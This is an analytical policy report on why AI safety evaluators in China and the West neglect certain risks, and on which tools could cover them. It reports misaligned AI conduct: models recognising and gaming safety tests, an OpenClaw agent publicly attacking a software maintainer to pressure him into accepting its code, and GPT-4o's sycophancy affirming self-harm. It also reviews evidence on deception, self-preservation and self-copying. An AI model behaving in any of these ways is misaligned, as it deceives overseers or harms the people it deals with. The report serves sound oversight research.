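| Delegation | Traces of another body's tests: only guidance so far | Traces of another body's tests: studies of labour markets, not of models | Traces of government tests: fits for Claude, no trace in China | Traces of another body's tests: none |
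| Politics | No gap, since the subject is not sensitive: does not fit | Gaps and official silence where jobs are sensitive: does not fit | Gaps and official silence: half fits, since official texts name the risk | A larger gap in China for abuses by the state: fits |

### Loss of control is hard to measure

Evidence on loss of control is abundant but weak. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of them independently rated whether each study actually measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

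Some studies addressed several properties, so there were 25 sets of ratings. None got the top mark on the last question. Strategic deception had the most evidence, with six assessments pointing towards it and one against. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. Overall, Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which in their scheme describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean that the danger is unlikely.

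The six reviewers did not search the literature exhaustively, and they favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results. Two of them also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this danger. Both the choice of studies and the affiliation should have raised their estimate of the danger, so their modest result is fairly credible for the models covered, which date from mid-2025 or earlier.

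Part of the weakness may be permanent, because researchers would have to let a model try to spread across the internet to show convincingly that it would. Evaluators of loss of control therefore face a limit similar to that faced by evaluators of slow harms, who can't observe the outcome before release.

#### Chinese models now recognise tests

The measurement problem is also getting worse, and it no longer affects mainly American models. Neo Research, an evaluation company in Singapore, gave Chinese models a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in fictional situations that threaten its goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose in a few months from almost nothing to near the American level. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80% on this measure. The Next Web's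 *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6 and 39% for GLM 5.1.

LatchBio, a biology software company, found something similar in ordinary technical work. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 referred to the test setup in about 61% of its runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 sometimes reasoned about a grader that did not exist. A model can mention a grader without behaving better because of it, so this figure does not show that Kimi K3 hides anything, but it does make good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

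These results also make one part of the October review outdated. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned against situational awareness, a model's ability to understand its own circumstances and act on that understanding. This was already the review's least stable conclusion, since more generous scoring reversed it. Recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness, but the results from newer models make the more generous scoring look more reasonable.

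#### Evaluators built the tests anyway

The evidence counts against difficulty of measurement as the reason risks go untested. Loss of control is hard to measure, yet evaluators have been adding it. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* adds loss of control as a third domain. Chinese evaluators have set red lines for loss of control and included it on Concordia AI's monitoring platform.

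Evaluators also lacked ready-made tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used language models to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU Code tells developers to consider. About 62% of the relevant questions concerned made-up answers and 31% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, which is unsurprising because the benchmarks consist largely of general knowledge and bias questions. Still, Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested 18 models for self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by the time the study appeared in August 2025. The laboratory was evidently willing to build tests for hard subjects it considered important.

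A defender of the measurement view could reply that evaluators can easily test loss of control in a crude way, even though it is hard to measure well. They can run a shutdown scenario in an afternoon and report a percentage, whatever the percentage means. This version of the view is more plausible, but it makes the other gaps harder to explain, because evaluators can test those crudely too. Researchers have already simulated teams of agents and asked models to help cancel an election, yet neither test has become routine for frontier evaluators in general.

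Nuclear knowledge also fits poorly with the explanation that evaluators neglect risks because they are hard to measure. The public record shows secret tests of classified knowledge but few public tests of unclassified nuclear science, which would be easier to write. This is the opposite of what that explanation predicts.

Evaluators may care more about how bad a harm would be than about how well they can measure it. The World Internet Conference says the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability evaluations and expert judgement, with limited real-world exposure. It still recommends testing before deployment for harms that could be urgent, widespread and hard to reverse. Severity helps to explain why loss of control gets tests and employment doesn't, but not why seizures of power get so few, since those could also be severe and irreversible.

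### What happened when agents spread

If the inheritance view is right, something new in the world should widen the list. AI agents offer a way to check this. Moltbook, the social network for agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Shanghai AI Laboratory's second round of tests, dated 18 days later on 15 February, included agents on Moltbook. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* lists the spread of autonomous agents as one of four reasons for the update. Regulators also acted within months. The standards committee TC260 issued guidelines on 1 July for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026).

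Chinese evaluators can respond to a new product very quickly. But the laboratory put the Moltbook experiment under an existing heading, uncontrolled AI research, instead of creating a new category, and it did not repeat its collusion test in the same round.

A well-known incident had a similar effect in the West. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic (2026) cites this as a warning sign in a study of misaligned behaviour by agents. For the study, it ran simulations on models from six developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. Because the harm came from one agent acting against one person, it fitted easily under loss of control, a risk evaluators already recognised, and gave them a reason to study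 that risk more closely.

Changes to company frameworks follow this pattern. When Meta widened its framework, it added a risk already on the shared list, and Google DeepMind did the same with manipulation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* helps explain why. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrated on categories chosen in advance and had no process for detecting new ones. A developer without such a process will mostly learn about new risks from other developers and regulators.

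The companies' frameworks are better evidence for inheritance than the timing of the agent tests. Almost any explanation predicts more research on agents once millions of people use them, and Shanghai AI Laboratory had run its collusion test six months before Moltbook existed. The frameworks show companies moving towards one another's lists, except on nuclear weapons. Meta names only chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI started with all four parts of CBRN but later moved nuclear risks to a lower class. Developers following habit alone would have kept nuclear weapons on their lists.

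### Official texts name jobs but not rulers

Employment is a good check on the political view because mass unemployment worries any government, and China's puts great weight on social stability. Chinese officials have still raised the subject, which one would not expect if sensitivity kept subjects out of testing. China Daily reported that TC260's 2025 framework warned of disruption to labour and employment structures. In the passage translated by the Carnegie Endowment, the committee says AI is changing traditional views on employment, fertility and education, and that this challenges the social order.

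Western and international documents also discuss these harms. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report lists disruption to labour markets and risks to human autonomy among systemic risks. It found no overall decline in employment, but lower demand for early-career workers in some exposed fields. Officials and scientists in both China and the West therefore discuss these harms openly while frontier evaluators in both leave them out of systematic testing, which a political explanation wouldn't predict.

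The lack of a method is a simpler explanation for the missing tests than fear of political embarrassment. A quarterly estimate of the jobs lost to each Chinese model would embarrass the government far more than a general warning would. But South Korea's central bank does publish unwelcome figures on young workers, and nobody has turned those into a test of individual models either.

The political view fits the evidence on power concentration much better. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), from a project that follows Chinese standards for Europe, lists nine ethical principles for AI safety, including keeping control with humans and rejecting monopolies. TC260 is therefore willing to write about control and private power. But a government could satisfy both principles while using AI to monitor its critics. The gap concerns the state's own conduct, as the political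 view predicts.

Of the four risks, this is also the one where the difference between China and the West best matches their politics. Western researchers have published refusal tests, and Anthropic has adopted one, while the main Chinese evaluators have published nothing comparable. Inheritance could also explain this, since Chinese evaluators have often followed Western ones after a delay. But they needed less than three weeks to test agents on Moltbook, while the first of these refusal tests has been public since March, nine months without a Chinese version. This is modest evidence that delay is not the whole reason.

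### Studies that never reach a developer

Delegation explains a gap only if another body does the testing and its findings reach someone who can act on them. The American government's nuclear work with Anthropic meets both conditions, because it produced a classifier that the company used. Nobody has found evidence of similar work in China, so it is unclear whether Chinese weapons scientists test models in secret or nobody tests them.

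Other bodies study parts of the remaining risks. Central banks track young people's employment. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, has examined banks' dependence on AI. According to the World Internet Conference, the board found in 2025 that a few companies supply most of the specialised chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI. If many banks rely on the same supplier, one disruption could affect them all at once. Agents running on one model can fail together in a similar way.

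But these bodies study markets and do not test particular models, and their findings do not regularly reach the people who decide whether to release a model. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Without such arrangements, a financial regulator could discover a dangerous interaction between trading agents and never tell the developer whose model was involved.

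Governments have not agreed on a division of labour either. Uuk and colleagues note that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the American centre focuses mainly on CBRN and cybersecurity. They regard such differences as implicit judgements about priorities. An evaluator who assumes that another institute covers a risk could easily be wrong.

### Less time and more expensive tests

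A simpler explanation, which testers often give, is that they can barely keep up with the risks they already test for. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers now had days with a model before its release instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. Larger tests also used more computing power. One company that had been asked for a harder hacking test said it would need to buy details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

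Cost does not seem to decide coverage, since evaluators run some expensive tests and leave out cheaper ones. Hacking tests are among the most expensive and also among the best established. A refusal test with 138 scenarios costs very little by comparison, as does checking whether three AI reviewers miss the same faults.

Cost may be a better reason for skipping the collusion test, but a laboratory that can test 13 models for self-replication could probably afford it. The simulation had 110 agents, so a run of 100 rounds takes 11,000 turns if each agent acts once per round. Only the ten fraudsters use the model being tested, which accounts for 1,000 of those turns. The other 10,000 run on a fairly small model.

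Limited access is not the main obstacle either, because evaluators can download many leading Chinese models. Tse and colleagues point out that open weights also let regulators, researchers and civil society evaluate models. The American testing centre, then called CAISI, tested Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 for help with hacking and biology and for resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking. Seven of the 13 models in Shanghai AI Laboratory's second round were also open to download, so their developers could not have limited the time or the number of attempts. Both evaluators still concentrated on familiar subjects when they had better access.

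A shortage of time does make it harder to add new tests. Suppose the core tests take an evaluator four days. A three-week window leaves 17 days to try a test for multi-agent failures, but a five-day window leaves one. The evaluator will keep the tests that a framework requires and postpone the rest. Shorter windows therefore make an inherited list of tests harder to change, even if lack of time had no part in creating it.

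Limited access can also discourage politically awkward tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give outside testers access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A tester who depends on a company's goodwill is unlikely to propose testing whether its chief executive could misuse the model.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Four risks in two countries give only eight cases, which is very few for choosing among five explanations. The cases are also not independent, because evaluators in Shanghai and London share software, attend the same meetings and help write the same research agendas. A gap in both places may therefore come from one side copying the other's decision. The sample is also biased, because evaluators neglect all four risks. On their own, these risks can't show how neglected risks differ from tested ones. Loss of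 control provides one comparison, but a proper study would need many more risks, including some that evaluators considered and rejected.

The causes also reinforce one another. If a risk is missing from the standard threat models, few people fund research on how to measure it. Its tests stay crude, which gives developers a respectable reason to keep leaving it out. Similarly, nuclear secrecy both justifies handing the testing to a government and stops private evaluators from developing good tests of their own.

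One way to compare the explanations is to ask which obstacle's removal would probably lead to regular testing. Usable benchmarks already exist for small teams of agents, so someone with authority over the list might only need to add such teams to it. Inheritance is therefore the best explanation for that gap. Cost and method are larger obstacles for markets in which many companies' agents interact.

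Slow harms go untested for two different reasons. Effects on employment and gradual disempowerment go untested mainly because nobody knows how to predict them from a model before release, so adding them to every framework would change little. For lost learning and emotional dependence, evaluators' habit of testing the model instead of the product probably matters more than difficulty of measurement, since researchers have measured effects on learning within a school term and changes in loneliness within a month.

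Delegation explains much of the gap in nuclear weapons evaluations in the United States, at least for Anthropic. For other Western developers, the belief that a terrorist's main problem is getting the material seems at least as important. For radiological weapons, developers' judgement of how severe the harm would be probably matters most. The evidence does not settle which explanation applies in China.

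The explanation for missing tests of power concentration depends on the country and on whose power is in question. A Chinese evaluator could have a good method and plenty of money and still be unable to publish a test of whether models help officials silence their critics. In the West, ordinary refusal tests seem to have been held back more by novelty and by disagreement over what counts as legitimate, and they are now spreading. Audits of a company's own leaders are harder to explain that way, because those leaders control the auditor's access.

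## Whether frontier evaluators should take on these risks

Knowing why a risk goes untested doesn't settle whether anyone should test for it. Evaluators may ignore unemployment out of habit, for example, but a test for it could still be useless. Even if politics prevents evaluators in China from testing for power concentration, that isn't a reason for evaluators elsewhere to avoid it.

Frontier evaluators could add the neglected risks to their routine model tests. Critics reply that evaluators should test a few risks well, or that other tools, such as incident reports and company audits, would work better. The best approach depends on the risk.

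### What experts fear most

Experts consider some of the neglected risks about as serious as the ones evaluators already test for, which is the main argument for testing more widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. 214 people completed all three rounds.

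The experts rated 24 risks, each covering only those in their own field. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by late 2030. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no new measures. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

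| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within the top five means little because the averages are so close. But power centralisation clearly belongs in the same group as weapons and cyberattacks, and it came second when the experts named the three risks that worried them most. Even so, MIT's separate mapping of policy documents found it among the least covered subjects.

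The survey's categories don't quite match the four neglected risks. Power centralisation includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking of rich companies rather than coups. The survey also groups nuclear weapons with cyberattacks and pathogens. Even with new measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 11% for inequality and unemployment, and at least 5% for every other risk, including multi-agent risks.

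These percentages summarise opinions, not measured frequencies. People who answer surveys about AI risk are probably more worried than most, and experts in a subject often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. The financial threshold for a catastrophe is also fairly low, since $100 billion is about 0.1% of the world's annual output.

Readers also can't simply combine the 18 risks into one probability. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the experts may often have had the same events in mind for different risks. If every answer referred to the same event, the total might be little more than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The survey is also weak evidence about Chinese opinion, because only 17 of the experts who gave a region were in Asia.

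More importantly, Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work. Their results are a good reason to address power concentration, but not necessarily by testing models.

A better argument for broader testing is that narrow tests miss problems nobody was looking for. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations failed to catch that GPT-4o had become so sycophantic that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Casper and Mindermann recommend quick, broad screening for unknown risks before release. Such screening could catch a model that obviously encourages loneliness, though it wouldn't measure users' loneliness three years later.

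### When a test is worth running

The case for a narrow remit starts from the idea that a test is useful to a decision-maker only if some result would change the decision. Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and an extra safeguard that would prevent all the damage costs $50 million. The developer should add the safeguard if the expected damage is more than $50 million.

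The developer could first run a weak test that flags 40% of dangerous models but also 20% of safe ones. A flag would raise the chance that the model is dangerous from 2% to 3.9%, and a pass would lower it to 1.5%.

| Damage if the model is dangerous | Expected damage with no test | After a flag | After a pass | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 million | $39 million | $15 million | Nothing |
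| $2 billion | $40 million | $78 million | $30 million | $5.8 million |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $392 million | $151 million | Nothing |

Whatever the test finds, the developer releases the model without the safeguard in the first row and adds the safeguard in the last. A test that cannot change any decision is worth nothing to the developer, however grave the risk, so this test has value only in the middle row, where a flag changes the decision. A better test, which caught 80% of dangerous models and flagged only 5% of safe ones, would be worth almost $13 million even in the first row.

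A weak test can also do harm if people trust it too much. In the last row, a developer that took a pass as proof of safety and dropped the safeguard would save $50 million but incur $151 million in expected damage. This is a danger with the neglected risks, since a company could advertise a good score on a crude test of "societal impact".

Testers also have limited time and money, and a longer list of risks can mean less thorough coverage. In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse, agents and sectors such as energy and finance to its safety benchmark. But according to AI Safety in China, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these subjects.

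This argument would count against many existing tests too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a company hasn't decided how it would respond to a bad result, its cyber tests may not change anything either. The obvious remedy is to attach consequences to the results, which evaluators could also do for a collusion test.

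Test results can also inform decisions by people other than the developer. A company that delays a release bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to others, so it may ignore a result that matters a great deal to the public. A ministry choosing a model or a legislature writing a law could still use that result, so publishing it can make it much more valuable.

On balance, evaluators have good reason to add tests for blind spots that agents on a team share, and tests of whether models refuse to help with abuses of power. Both cost little, and developers can act on the results by using a different model to check the work or by retraining the one that failed. Evaluators have much less reason to forecast job losses, because the forecast would be largely guesswork and a developer would be unlikely to cancel a release because of it.

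### Reports, trials and audits

Some of these risks come from how companies and governments use AI, so fixing the model would not be enough. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, suggests that competition policy and labour protections may be needed as well as technical measures. Governments would also need ways to find out what is going wrong. The table lists a possible tool for each risk and existing bodies that could run it, although most of these bodies would need new powers or money.

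| Risk | Tool | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent failures | Incident reporting | CNCERT, the national cybersecurity response team | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Slow societal harms | Long-term monitoring and field trials | National Bureau of Statistics for jobs; the internet regulator for chatbots | Bureau of Labor Statistics for jobs; Federal Trade Commission for chatbots |
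| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Classified government testing | China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Power concentration | Company audits | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, for private abuses only | Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress |

Incident reporting suits multi-agent failures because a reporting body could combine records that the companies involved hold separately. CNCERT already warns the public about flaws in OpenClaw and advises companies and developers on using it.

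Existing reporting rules do not clearly cover damage that two ordinary agents cause together. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as stolen model weights or loss of control, and New York allows about 72 hours for a report. GCSP proposes a standard definition that adds autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards and deception that gets past safety measures, but it does not clearly cover this case either, so regulators would have to add it. They should also collect near misses, which are more common than disasters and easier to learn from.

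**Long-term monitoring** can be cheap. One study that Casper and Mindermann cite found that posts about emotional dependence in a ChatGPT forum rose sharply almost six months before the mainstream press reported the problem. Forum users are not typical, so counting their posts is a poor way to estimate how many people are affected, but a regulator could treat such a rise as a reason to start a proper study.

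**Field trials** could then show whether a product is causing the harm. Casper and Mindermann suggest running small controlled trials before wider use, as drug companies do. A developer could run one during an ordinary launch by giving the new version to a random group of users and comparing them with users who still have the old one. The 1.8 million people in the earlier example are too many for a trial before release, but they are less than 1% of the users of a chatbot with several hundred million users.

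Such a trial would still have problems. Users would have to consent to questions about their health, and some would also use a rival chatbot. The results might take a year, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. The trial would therefore be more useful for judging lasting design choices, such as whether a chatbot remembers personal conversations, than any one model.

Classified testing is the best option for nuclear weapons, and the American government may already have a suitable opportunity to do it. A presidential order of June 2026 called for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme concentrates on cybersecurity, but the nuclear agency could run its tests in the same period. Tests for radiological weapons need less secrecy, so the civilian regulators that license radioactive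 sources could help write them.

Company audits are the best way to find out whether leaders can use a model without its safeguards, but they would be new to most of the industry. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a role similar to that of a dedicated chief risk officer.

The American auditor in the table has an important advantage because the president cannot dismiss its head. But it mainly examines government bodies and spending, so Congress would have to give it power to inspect AI developers. The Chinese centre could look for a model's hidden loyalty to a company founder, but it is part of the state, and China has no auditor independent enough to investigate how the country's leaders use AI.

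### What China and the West could do together

Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, suggested at the group's first meeting on 31 March 2026 exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's test results. Similar arrangements already exist for electrical goods, where one country accepts a safety test done in another and the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat it.

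Mutual recognition would require evaluators to agree on much more than the test questions. A model's score can depend on its tools, its computing budget and how hard the tester tries to get its best performance, so Casper and Mindermann want evaluators to report these details. Open weights would help build trust, because an American evaluator could download a Chinese model and rerun a Chinese test before accepting the result. Chinese evaluators could not check a closed American model in the same way.

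This arrangement would also do little for the neglected risks at first, since countries can only recognise tests that somebody runs. It would naturally begin with cyber offence and biology. Tests of small teams of agents could follow fairly soon, because researchers have already built several benchmarks for them.

Scientists may be able to cooperate on slow harms sooner than governments can. The Singapore Consensus describes research on AI's wider social effects as "greatly under-emphasized". It also treats some work on evaluating risks as an area where competitors gain from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Its contributors took part as individuals, so the document doesn't bind their governments or employers. But researchers in Shanghai and London could run the same chatbot trial with the same questionnaire without a treaty.

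Official talks on AI between China and the United States have moved quickly since September. The two governments held their first AI dialogue that month as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, they announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

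On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most promising statement for evaluators, saying that the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's remarks afterwards, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), covered military AI, chips and trade but did not mention an agreement on testing.

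Of the four neglected risks, nuclear and radiological weapons are the easiest for the two governments to discuss. TC260's warning and the American tests of Claude show that both sides already take the danger seriously, and they could start with the protocol on terrorists that Bessent promised in May. Neither side would share its weapons knowledge or detailed results, but they could tell each other whether they test models for nuclear risks and agree on how to send a warning if an open-weight model turned out to be dangerous.

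Multi-agent failures are a plausible second subject because the incident channel might be used to report them. If trading agents in one country set off a crash that was spreading abroad, the other government would want to know within minutes. But *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the alert system officials discussed in September was for incidents that threaten national security. The two governments would have to decide whether an accident with no attacker counts as one.

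Jobs and mental health could fit within a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, but neither government has publicly put them on the agenda. Power concentration is the least likely subject, because each government would be inviting a rival to comment on how it treats its own citizens.

The Shenzhen agreement on military AI is related to this subject but doesn't address it. Bessent said both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but neither has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A leader who personally ordered AI-controlled forces to put down a protest would satisfy that wording.
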